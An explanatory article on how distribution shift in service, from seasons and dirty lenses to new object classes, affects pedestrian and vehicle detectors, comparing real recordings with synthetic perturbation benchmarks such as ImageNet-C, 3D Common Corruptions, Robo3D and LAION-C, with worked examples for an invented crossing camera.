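# Testing perception systems against the changes they meet in service, compared with synthetic perturbation tests

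## How conditions change after a perception system is installed

A perception system turns readings from sensors, such as cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), into a description of the surroundings, such as where there are pedestrians, lorries and free road. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and some traffic signals have one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes such machines as a chain that senses, understands, decides and acts. Perception is the understanding stage, and its mistakes affect the decisions and actions that follow, so a car does not brake for a person its perception system has missed.

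Most perception systems today contain a model trained on labelled examples, such as street photographs in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. Engineers test the model on examples held back from training and install it if it scores well. The system's service life, which runs from installation to retirement and includes updates and replaced parts, may last many years. During that time, the light changes with the seasons, lenses collect dirt, technicians swap components, and vehicles appear that did not exist when the engineers gathered their examples.

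The example used throughout is an invented camera that a town mounts on a pole beside a signalised crossing near a school. Its software detects pedestrians and vehicles, and the signal keeps traffic stopped while anyone is still on the road. The supplier trained the model on footage from May and June, and the contract runs for five years. Similar systems exist. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) describes pedestrian detection for adaptive crossing signals, though its simulated evaluation assumed consistent lighting. *CLIFE* (2026) reports on a camera and lidar system at 12 signalised intersections, with measured results for sun, cloud and light rain but only qualitative ones for heavy rain and glare at night.

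### How engineers score a detector

The simplest score is the miss rate, the share of real objects that the detector fails to report. If 200 pedestrians use the crossing and the detector finds 190, the miss rate is 5%. The miss rate means little without the number of false alarms, since a detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would never miss one. Mean average precision takes both kinds of error into account. For each class of object, it averages precision (the share of reported objects that are really there) over all levels of recall (the share of real objects found), and then it averages the results over the classes. Models that label every pixel are usually scored by mean intersection over union. For each class, this score divides the number of pixels that both the model and the human label assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, and then averages the results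 over the classes.

Weather can change these scores a lot. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a device that uses air pressure to reduce the effect of rain on a vehicle's camera. In December rain, the pedestrian detection rate was 8.3% without the device and 41.6% with it. Each figure comes from 100 seconds of recording, so they are better evidence of how badly rain can affect a camera than of its effect on an ordinary wet day.

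An average over all classes can also hide the risk a town is worried about, such as missed pedestrians after dark. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) breaks the losses down by type of object. Bus detection fell most, and truck detection fell by more than 80% in several of the snow and night cases. Pedestrian detection usually fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, with larger losses mainly at night.

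### What can shift

Statisticians treat the data that a system meets as draws from a probability distribution. Write X for the input, here an image from the crossing camera, and Y for the correct label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pairing of image and label. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define drift between two times t and u as any difference between the joint distributions at those times:

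P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y)

Change in the data over time is sometimes called concept drift. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the data a model's makers trained or tested it on and the data it receives in use. This difference can exist from the first day, for example if the supplier filmed only in large southern cities and the system is installed in a small northern town.

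The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y), and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the common names for shifts according to which factor changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, so the pictures look different but any given picture should still get the same label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. At the crossing, the training footage shows long June days, but in December it is dusk at four in the afternoon.

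In label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change while the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, children become rare at a crossing when school closes for the summer. Label shift can cause errors. Suppose a certain blurred upright shape appears in 20% of images of cyclists and 10% of images of pedestrians, and that 10% of road users are cyclists and the rest are pedestrians. By Bayes' rule, the shape is a cyclist with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.09), or about 18%, so "pedestrian" is the better guess. If the town then opens a cycle lane and half the road users are cyclists, the probability rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%. A model that still answers "pedestrian" is wrong on two-thirds of such shapes.

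Labels can also change meaning, which changes P(Y | X) and is called concept shift. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax reform that changes which taxpayers count as compliant. For the camera, a new traffic rule might make riders of electric scooters count as vehicles instead of pedestrians. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any learned model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure. New footage would not reveal the change unless someone relabelled it under the new rule.

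A new class is a kind of object that was absent from the training labels. In the notation of Webb and colleagues, its probability is zero at time t and above zero at time u. When the first delivery robot appears at a crossing, a model with no label for it can only label it as something else or leave it out. Hodge and colleagues count new classes as label shift, a term others reserve for changes in how often existing classes occur.

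Sensors also change, even when the street does not. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that produce blurred images and mountings that degrade and vibrate. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, add wear, contamination and misalignment in long outdoor use. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) points out that rain or fog changes the image of the scene, while hail can damage the lens itself, ice can cover it and condensation can blur it. Most authors count all this as changed inputs, but a dirty lens can also change P(Y | X), because a small dark patch that used to mean a distant person may now mean a speck of mud.

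Several conditions normally change at once, which is why Webb and colleagues reject definitions that require all the other factors to stay fixed. At the crossing, December brings darkness, hoods and umbrellas, fewer cyclists, and road salt on the lens, so a test that reproduces only the darkness leaves out the other changes.

### How fast, and does it come back?

For testing, it matters whether a change is sudden or gradual, and whether it is recurring or permanent, that is, whether the old conditions return.

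*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives equipment failure as an example of sudden drift. Replacing a camera is another example. The suitable test is to compare the system before and after the change. If the work is planned, the town can make this comparison in advance by running the old and new cameras side by side on the same traffic.

Webb and colleagues call drift gradual if the distance between distributions stays below some small limit over every window of a given length. A monitor that compares this week with last week may therefore never raise an alarm while a lens hazes over, because no week differs much from the one before. To detect such gradual change, the town has to compare current footage with a fixed reference, such as labelled footage from the month of installation.

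Two kinds of slow change require different test samples. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes a smooth change in the process that generates the data from a transition in which an old and a new process coexist. Haze on a lens changes smoothly, so a tester needs samples at several levels of haze. The arrival of delivery robots is a transition, because their share of the traffic grows while each robot stays the same. The tester can therefore measure the miss rate on robots once and recalculate the overall miss rate as their share grows.

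Recurring change is the easiest kind to test for, because it can be sampled in advance. Webb and colleagues give the four seasons as an example of a cycle, and note that drift is inherently predictable when something about it is constant, such as the length of the cycle. The town can therefore record for a full year before it relies on the camera, although one winter will not necessarily represent all winters, since their onset and length vary. The recording also has to be spread over the year. Webb and colleagues distinguish the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between its start and its end, from its path length, which is the sum of all the changes along the way. From one June to the next, the magnitude may be close to zero while the path length is large, so an inspection every June would miss failures that happen every January.

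A permanent change has no earlier cycle to sample. A vehicle type that reaches the market in year three cannot appear in footage the supplier recorded in year zero. The supplier can test beforehand how the system reacts to unfamiliar objects in general, but can test its performance on the new vehicle only after someone has recorded that vehicle. From then on, the old test set is out of date for that part of the traffic.

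For the crossing camera, the five years might look like this.

| Change | What shifts | Time pattern | Can the town record it before installation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low winter sun, early darkness, snow | Inputs | Recurring, yearly | Yes, over one winter or preferably several |
| School holidays | Class frequencies | Recurring | Yes |
| New cycle lane | Class frequencies | Sudden, permanent | No, but it can reweight existing footage |
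| Haze and scratches on the lens | Sensor | Gradual | Partly, with worn lenses from older cameras |
| Mounting knocked out of line | Sensor | Sudden, until repair | Yes, by tilting the camera on purpose |
| Successor camera in year three | Sensor | Sudden, permanent | Only if that model is already on sale |
| Scooter riders count as vehicles | Meaning of labels | Sudden, permanent | It can relabel old footage once it knows the rule |
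| Delivery robots | New class | Permanent, with a growing share | No |

### Which conditions count, and how much

A system is meant to work only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions its maker specifies. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, mentions limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Vehicle regulation now uses the idea. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe the domain, including weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law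 firm's summary.

A model can handle a condition badly even if the condition lies inside its declared domain. Hodge and colleagues explain this with a traffic sign reader for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its domain. Rare European signs are inside it, but the model may still fail on them because the training images contain too few examples or because of how the engineers set up the training. Similarly, writing "all seasons, day and night" into the contract for the crossing camera does not show that footage from May and June covers January.

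Some conditions within the domain occur more often than others. An operating condition is any describable state of the surroundings or the sensor, such as low winter sun or a dirty lens, and exposure is the share of operating time or of encounters that falls under it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that the safety standards for road vehicles use the term less consistently. ISO 26262 defines exposure as a state of being in a situation that a failure could make hazardous, whereas ISO 21448 also describes it as a probability of meeting the conditions that trigger a hazard. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, measuring exposure by duration suits faults with an immediate effect, such as headlights that go out at night, and measuring it by frequency suits faults that matter only in a particular event, such as an airbag that fails in a collision.

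The overall miss rate depends on whether exposure is measured in operating hours or in pedestrians. If e_c is the share of exposure that falls in condition c and m_c is the miss rate in that condition, the overall miss rate is the sum of e_c × m_c over all conditions. Suppose a camera at a pedestrian crossing misses 20% of pedestrians in low sun and 2% otherwise, and that low sun fills 2% of the operating hours. Weighted by hours, the miss rate is about 2.4%. But if low sun coincides with the walk to school, 10% of all pedestrians may cross in it. Weighted by pedestrians, the miss rate is then 3.8%, and more than half of the misses occur in low sun.

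### Altering images or recording the real thing

A tester can find m_c for low sun, fog or a dirty lens using either real or simulated data. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) finds both kinds in the data sets that researchers use. Some teams collect samples in the wild, and others simulate change by altering colour or viewing angle or by adding noise and blur.

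A perturbation test uses an algorithm to alter existing images or sensor readings, for example by adding artificial fog. The method takes little effort and is repeatable, and the original labels still apply because the pedestrians are in the same places. It also allows a clean comparison of the same scene with and without fog. Recording a real shift in conditions takes months or years, as with the eight months of thermal images from a single location in *Seasons in Drift*. Somebody has to label the recordings, and the worst conditions may not occur while the camera is running. Foggy and clear days are also harder to compare in real recordings because different people cross on each day.

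A synthetic perturbation test replaces an image x with an altered image g(x) and keeps the label y. It can therefore imitate changed inputs and some sensor faults, but it doesn't change the mix of classes or the meaning of the labels, and it includes new kinds of object, such as delivery robots, only if somebody pastes them in. Even for changed inputs, the test's value depends on whether g resembles the actual effect of the weather or the worn part. For example, adding artificial snow to footage shot in June leaves the people in it wearing summer clothes.

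A perturbation test is thus a cheap proxy for the real condition, and when it can replace a recording may depend on what the town wants from it. To choose between two suppliers, the town needs altered images on which the two detectors rank in the same order as they would in a real winter. To decide whether children can rely on the signal in January, it needs the miss rate, and a proxy that ranks detectors correctly could still get that number badly wrong.

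## What theory says a test can prove about other conditions

A town cannot test five years of service in advance, but it can test some conditions and put the results into the formula for the overall miss rate. The formula is the sum of e_c × m_c over all conditions, where e_c is the exposure, meaning the share of pedestrians who fall under condition c, and m_c is the miss rate in that condition. By the law of total probability, the formula is exact if every pedestrian falls under exactly one condition. The following example uses invented figures for the crossing camera.

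| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate | Contribution (percentage points) | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 1% | 0.70 | 27% |
| Night | 22% | 4% | 0.88 | 34% |
| Rain or fog | 6% | 8% | 0.48 | 19% |
| Low sun | 2% | 25% | 0.50 | 20% |
| All | 100% | | 2.56 | 100% |

The camera misses 2.56% of pedestrians overall, and a fifth of those misses happen in low sun, when only one pedestrian in fifty crosses. The overall miss rate depends heavily on the mix of conditions. If the supplier's footage from May and June is 90% clear day, 8% night and 2% rain, the same camera misses 1.38%. In a December with 45% clear day, 40% night, 9% rain or fog and 6% low sun, it misses 4.27%.

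Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the simpler case of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. With Germany's actual ratio of cats to dogs, accuracy is 90.7%. Similarly, two towns with the same list of conditions can have very different miss rates because the conditions occur at different frequencies. For this reason, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats an autonomous vehicle's operating domain as a probability distribution over scenarios.

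The identity also holds if the miss rate varies within a condition, but then m_c may not carry over to another site. Suppose the 8% miss rate for rain or fog combines 4% in drizzle and 28% in dense fog, with five pedestrians in drizzle for every one in fog. In a valley where half of those pedestrians cross in fog, the combined miss rate would be 16%. Wiesbrock therefore recommends splitting conditions until all samples within each one are likely to have the same failure rate, but concedes that testers can hardly ever do this systematically.

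Software engineers have long called the exposures an operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to image classifiers. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and weights each cell's error by how often inputs fall in it. On a set of handwritten digits, the plain average error over cells was 10.7% and the weighted average was 3.7%. On a set of small colour photographs, the weighting made little difference (23.8% against 23.4%).

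Zhao and colleagues also suggest assuming, as a precaution, that the model always fails in cells nobody has tested. If the town has never tested the camera in low sun, the other three conditions contribute 2.06 points to the overall miss rate and low sun contributes between 0 and 2 points, so the overall rate lies between 2.06% and 4.06%. This range assumes nothing about low sun except its exposure. It is narrow because low sun is rare, but it doesn't show how likely the camera is to miss a child who crosses in low sun.

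### Bounding the error in a condition without labels

To narrow the range, the town needs some argument from the conditions it has tested to the one it has not. The best-known argument comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier h with two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", chosen from a class H of classifiers that the training method could produce. If S is the old setting and T the new one, then

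error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The divergence d compares how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree in S and in T. It is twice the largest difference between the two rates for any pair. The joint error λ is the sum of the errors in S and T for h\*, the classifier in H with the lowest such sum.

The proof uses summer as the old setting and winter as the new one. In winter, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement in winter exceeds the rate in summer by at most ½ d. In summer, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their summer disagreement rate is at most the sum of their summer errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

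The town can measure the first term on its old test set. It can estimate the divergence from unlabelled footage by training another classifier to tell summer images from winter ones. The fewer mistakes that classifier makes, the larger the divergence. If it makes none, d reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound permits an error of 100%. Snow on the ground could have this effect even if the pedestrian detector ignores snow. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) also points out that finding the best separating classifier is intractable for neural networks, and that a worse one underestimates the divergence, so the result is no longer a guarantee.

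The joint error λ is a harder problem because it includes the error of h\* in winter, which nobody can calculate without labelled winter images. A town that had those images could measure its own detector's error on them directly.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method avoids this. In one construction, the old data lie at the odd-numbered points on a line, all labelled 0, and the new data lie at the even-numbered points in between. Simple classifiers can barely tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is tiny. But the new labels could be all 0 or all 1, and both possibilities fit the old data perfectly. Whatever answers a method gives, its error rates under the two possibilities add to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them. At the crossing, the equivalent would be dark upright shapes in January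 footage that might be people in winter coats or newly installed bollards. A second theorem shows that a small joint error is not enough either, if the divergence is large. Both results hold even when P(Y | X) is the same in the two settings, so assuming that only the pictures change doesn't help.

These theorems concern the worst case. Models that do well on ordinary images often also do well on shifted ones, but this is an observed pattern that does not follow from the bound.

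Breitholtz and Johansson measured how useful such bounds are. Of the 25 published bounds in their table, 22 contain a term that requires labels from the new setting, and none of the original papers had computed the full value of its bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on two tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, which they had built so that the old data included every kind of image in the new data. At first all four bounds were above 100% error, so they gave no information. Some fell to useful values once they used part of the training data to set the starting point of the analysis. The best bound that needed no labels from the new setting relied on importance weights, which they assumed were known exactly.

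### Reweighting the old test results

Importance weighting corrects the mix of a test set after the fact. It gives each test example x the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

which is how much more common such an example is in the new setting than in the old. The weighted average of the errors then estimates the error in the new setting. When x is just the operating condition, this is the exposure identity again. To turn the supplier's May and June results into a December estimate, the town multiplies each clear-day result by 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, each night result by 5 and each result in rain by 4.5.

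For low sun, the weight is 0.06 / 0, which is undefined. If the town leaves that condition out and rescales the others, it estimates 2.95%, but the true December figure is 4.27%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states formally that every input that can occur in the new setting must have at least some minimum density in the old one, and that the method is otherwise "inapplicable without modification". *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example in which the original sample contains no women, so no set of weights on the men can make up for their absence.

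Conditions that are rare in the test set can also make the estimate unstable. If the supplier's test set has 1,000 pedestrians, only 20 of them crossed in rain, so one extra miss among those 20 raises the December estimate by 0.45 points. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) likewise notes that standard importance weighting can be unstable in finite samples. An irrelevant difference between the settings can make this much worse. In a simulation in *Mandoline* (2021), every new example had a meaningless feature that very few old examples had. Importance weighting put nearly all the weight on those few, and its estimate was worse than the uncorrected one. Snow on the ground could have the same effect at the crossing if the old footage includes one snowy morning.

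Even with plenty of data, importance weighting assumes that P(Y | X) has not changed, which Breitholtz and Johansson say cannot be verified statistically. In *Impossibility Theorems*, Ben-David and colleagues show why this assumption matters with two examples that have the same labelled old data and the same unlabelled new data. In the first, training on reweighted data brings the error in the new setting close to zero, while ordinary training gets everything wrong. In the second, the new labels are flipped and the results reverse.

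### What an altered image keeps fixed

If low sun or fog is absent from the test set, a tester may try to manufacture it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the resulting score for a classifier f as

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

D is the original distribution of images and labels, and C is a collection of alterations such as blur or fog. The tester draws an image x with its label y from D, applies an alteration c from C to x, and checks whether the classifier still gives the label y.

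In the formula, every label comes from D, so such a test cannot change the mix of classes, the meaning of labels or the list of objects. A class with probability zero in D still has probability zero after any alteration. The label stays the same even if an alteration hides a pedestrian completely, so the formula counts "no pedestrian" as an error.

The scenes stay fixed as well. An image depends on the scene s (who is there, what they wear, how they move) and on the viewing conditions. The true miss rate in fog is an average over the scenes that occur in fog, whereas the perturbation test averages over the scenes in the original footage:

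true rate = Σ_s P_fog(s) × m(s, real fog)

test result = Σ_s P_D(s) × m(s, artificial fog)

Suppose the artificial fog is perfect, so that the miss rates m are identical in both lines, and that in fog the detector misses 5% of adults and 20% of children. Children make up 10% of the pedestrians in the supplier's footage, so the test gives an overall miss rate of 6.5%. On foggy school mornings 40% of the pedestrians are children, and the true rate is 11%. Reweighting can correct this error because the footage contains children, but it cannot correct for people who hurry across with their heads down under umbrellas if nobody in the footage does so.

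Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the distribution over C to approximate how often each alteration occurs in the real world, but their benchmark gives its 15 types of alteration equal weight. Equal weights can reverse the ranking of two products. The crossing camera's four miss rates average 9.5%, while a rival with miss rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 12% averages 6%. Weighted by exposure, however, the rival misses 2.88% of pedestrians and the crossing camera misses 2.56%. The town might still prefer the rival for its performance in low sun, but it should not expect fewer misses overall.

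### Speed of change and sensitivity

All these results compare one old setting with one new one. A lens that hazes over for years passes through a continuous series of settings, and Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, derives a bound for that case. Let r(t) be the model's expected loss at time t, over a service period of length T. The variance of r over the period satisfies

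Var(r) ≤ (β² T / π²) ∫₀ᵀ E ‖J(X_t) Ẋ_t‖² dt

Ẋ_t is the velocity of the input, or how fast and in which direction the sensor readings are changing. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how strongly each model output responds to a small change in each input. Their product is large only if the readings change quickly in a direction the model is sensitive to. The constant β limits how much the loss can change for a given change in the model's output.

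The first step of the proof uses a classical inequality that limits the variance of any smooth curve in terms of the average square of its slope. For example, if the camera's miss rate rose steadily from 2% to 6% over five years, its standard deviation over time would be 1.15 points, below the inequality's limit of 1.27 points. The second step replaces the slope of the loss with the Jacobian times the velocity.

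The bound applies only if the model stays frozen, the inputs move without jumps, and the meaning of the labels does not change over time, so it does not cover a new camera in year three or a new rule for scooters. The loss must also change at most β times as fast as the model's output. That can fail even when P(Y | X) is constant over time, because the inputs may move into a region where the right answer is different while the model's output hardly changes. Landers adds a remainder term for this and tested it in simulation. In all 400 runs in which the label probabilities varied with the input, the bound failed without the remainder and held with it.

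The bound also limits only how much the loss varies, not how high it is. A detector that misses every pedestrian for five years has a loss variance of zero. The main field experiment shows a milder case of steady but poor performance. It used ten batches of readings from 16 gas sensors that drifted over three years. Landers estimated four directions of drift from the first five batches, trained classifiers to be less sensitive along them, and tested the frozen classifiers on the last five. Accuracy, averaged over five gases, rose from 57.6% with standard training to 68.0%, and the variance of the loss fell by about half. Reducing sensitivity equally in all directions lowered the variance much further, but accuracy fell to 50.3%.

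Two further experiments, on air quality and electricity demand, gave weaker support. With directions estimated in advance, the method reduced the variance in four of ten runs on air quality and eight of ten on electricity demand, where randomly chosen directions worked about as well. None of the experiments used a camera.

A perturbation test with a mild alteration measures roughly how much a model's output changes when the image moves in one particular direction. The result is informative about drift if real haze moves the image the same way. In a simulation with a single known direction of drift, Landers trained models to be insensitive along a direction 20 degrees off, and the variance of their loss was 1.39 times that of correctly aligned models. With a direction at right angles to the drift, it was 29.6 times as high, and most of the benefit was gone. A detector that passes a test with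 artificial haze may therefore still be sensitive to real haze if the algorithm changes the pixels differently from a worn lens.

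## Benchmarks made by altering images and sensor readings

The best-known perturbation test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It tests image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole photograph, such as a breed of dog, so it doesn't measure whether a camera system detects a pedestrian in a street. But later tests for detectors, street scenes and lidar reuse its design and much of its scoring.

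### How ImageNet-C works

The test starts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich took its 50,000 validation photographs, which classifiers do not see in training, and wrote programs that alter them in 15 ways, called corruptions.

| Group | Alterations |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
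| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each program has five severities, from barely visible to nearly destroying the picture. Every photograph therefore has 75 altered copies, for a total of 3.75 million images. The programs add random variation where possible, so each photograph gets its own fog cloud. Every copy keeps the label of its original. A researcher runs an already trained classifier on all the copies and counts its errors.

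Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 alterations used for testing, because a classifier trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra alterations, such as spatter on the lens, for tuning a model.

The main score compares a classifier f with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E_{s,c} is the error rate under alteration c at severity s, the corruption error is

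CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors allows for the fact that some alterations are harder than others. The average over the 15 alterations is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second score first subtracts each network's error on unaltered ("clean") images:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c}(f) − E_clean(f)) / Σ_s (E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet))

The two scores can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example for fog.

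| Error rate | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum over severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 40% | 44% | 52% | 60% | 68% | 76% | 300 |
| New classifier | 20% | 26% | 36% | 45% | 54% | 64% | 225 |

The corruption error is 225 / 300 = 75%, so the new classifier makes a quarter fewer mistakes in fog than the reference network. The relative corruption error is (225 − 100) / (300 − 200) = 125%, because fog adds an average of 25 percentage points to the new classifier's error rate and 20 to the reference network's.

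Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate design, had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on altered images mostly because they did better on all images. For a town that wants few missed pedestrians, the error rate itself matters more than the size of the drop in accuracy. Still, accuracy on clean images doesn't fully predict mCE. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4%).

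### Street scenes and fog that depends on distance

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 alterations to three collections for object detectors: Pascal VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. If P_{c,s} is the detector's average precision under alteration c at severity s, their main score is the mean performance under corruption,

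mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P_{c,s}

where N_c = 15 and N_s = 5. Dividing mPC by the clean score gives the share of performance that the detector keeps. Faster R-CNN, a common detector at the time, kept 60% on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, where its average precision fell from 36.4 to 12.2. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes, which is relevant to a camera that has to see a child at the far kerb. The comparison with Pascal VOC is rough, though, because that collection's score is more lenient about where the detector draws its boxes.

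The share of its original score that a detector keeps on altered images can also be a misleading measure of robustness. On COCO, Faster R-CNN kept 50% of its average precision with one image-processing network and 57% with a larger one. Both versions lost about 18 points, and the larger one kept a higher share because it started from a higher score.

Researchers have since applied the method to fixed cameras like the one at the crossing. *OD-VIRAT* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on surveillance footage, mostly filmed from the tops of buildings, after adding noise, motion blur, snow or elastic distortion. All ten scenes show daytime, so the test does not cover night.

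ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface and draws its fog without regard to distance. In real fog, a person ten metres away is much clearer than a lorry at the end of the street. Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, correct this with a depth map, which gives the distance d(x) to whatever appears at pixel x. The foggy image is

I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x))

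R is the clean image, A is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and β sets the fog's density. With β = 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from a pedestrian at 10 metres reaches the camera, compared with 30% from a lorry at 60 metres.

Depth also makes blur more realistic. To imitate a badly focused lens, the program splits the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to its distance from the focus, and recombines them. For motion blur, it turns the image into a cloud of points, moves a virtual camera through it, and combines the views, so that near objects blur more than distant ones. The full set has 20 alterations, including shadows, changes of viewpoint, and objects that block one another.

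Kar and colleagues compared their focus effects with images from Adobe After Effects, a commercial program that often needs expensive manual work. A model's errors on the two kinds of image correlated at 0.80, and ordinary defocus blur matched the After Effects images less well. This is evidence that the cheaper effects can replace the expensive ones, but because both are computer-made, it doesn't show that either matches a real lens. Estimating depth from a single photograph with a neural network can also avoid the expense of measuring it, since the resulting errors correlated at 0.79 with those under measured depth.

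Combining the training methods DeepAugment and AugMix improved scores on ImageNet-C significantly more than on the depth-based version. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C may therefore be specific to alterations that ignore depth.

### Simulated lidar faults

Lidar produces a cloud of points rather than an image, so most camera alterations do not apply to it. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines eight alterations for lidar, each at three severities, and applies them to four driving datasets.

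| Condition or fault | What the program does to the points |
|---|---|
| Fog | Weakens each return with distance, and moves the point if the fog itself reflects more strongly |
| Snow | Places simulated snow particles in the path of each beam |
| Wet ground | Weakens returns from the road and deletes those too faint to register |
| Motion blur | Shifts every point by a small random amount |
| Dust or insects on the sensor | Deletes all points from randomly chosen beams |
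| Interference from other lidars | Shifts a random share of the points by a large amount |
| Dark vehicles that reflect little light | Deletes a share of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles |
| A different lidar model | Deletes whole beams and thins out the others |

The fog, snow and wet-ground programs follow physical models. In fog, for example, the strength of a return from distance R is multiplied by exp(−2αR), where α is the attenuation coefficient and the 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the fog twice. The simulated sensor faults are cruder, since the program removes beams at random, whereas a clump of dirt would probably block neighbouring directions. The program for a different lidar imitates a lower resolution but leaves out other differences between the devices. It could still help a town that plans to replace its lidar with a simpler one.

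When lidar points vanish from a dark car, the program keeps the correct box around it because the car is still on the road. A detector that fails to find the car is therefore scored as missing it.

Kong and colleagues tested 34 models and variants. Some recent models that label every lidar point did well on unaltered data but were less robust than MinkUNet, the reference model. Choosing a lidar system only by its score on unaltered data could therefore lead to one that performs worse in fog or with missing beams.

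Tests of a system that combines camera and lidar need alterations that are consistent across both sensors. Suppose fog has an attenuation of 0.02 per metre for both. Light from an object 30 metres away reaches the camera at 55% of its strength, while the lidar pulse falls to 30% over the round trip. Adding fog only to the camera images would make the lidar look like a better backup than it is. Other faults, such as mud on the camera lens, affect only one sensor. A loose mounting can leave both readings clean but misaligned, so that the system places a pedestrian seen by the camera where the lidar detects an empty road.

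### When the training data already contain the test

ImageNet-C was meant to measure how well a classifier handles image corruptions it was not trained on. That worked while researchers trained classifiers on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but many newer models learn from enormous collections of web images, which include noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed ones.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's alterations. They also created a new distortion that redraws a picture as short vertical lines. A large model classified 51% of these pictures correctly, and 94% after training on similarly distorted pictures. A high score on a familiar alteration is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle an unfamiliar one.

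A town benefits if the supplier trained the detector on foggy streets and it now works in fog. But the fog score is then little evidence of how the detector would handle an effect that nobody anticipated. If the supplier trained on the same artificial fog that the tester uses, the score may be too high even for real fog.

LAION-C replaces the old alterations with six that should be rare even on the web. It applies each one at five severities to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and tools, for a total of 131,040 images. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Random guesses would be correct about 6% of the time.

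| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% |
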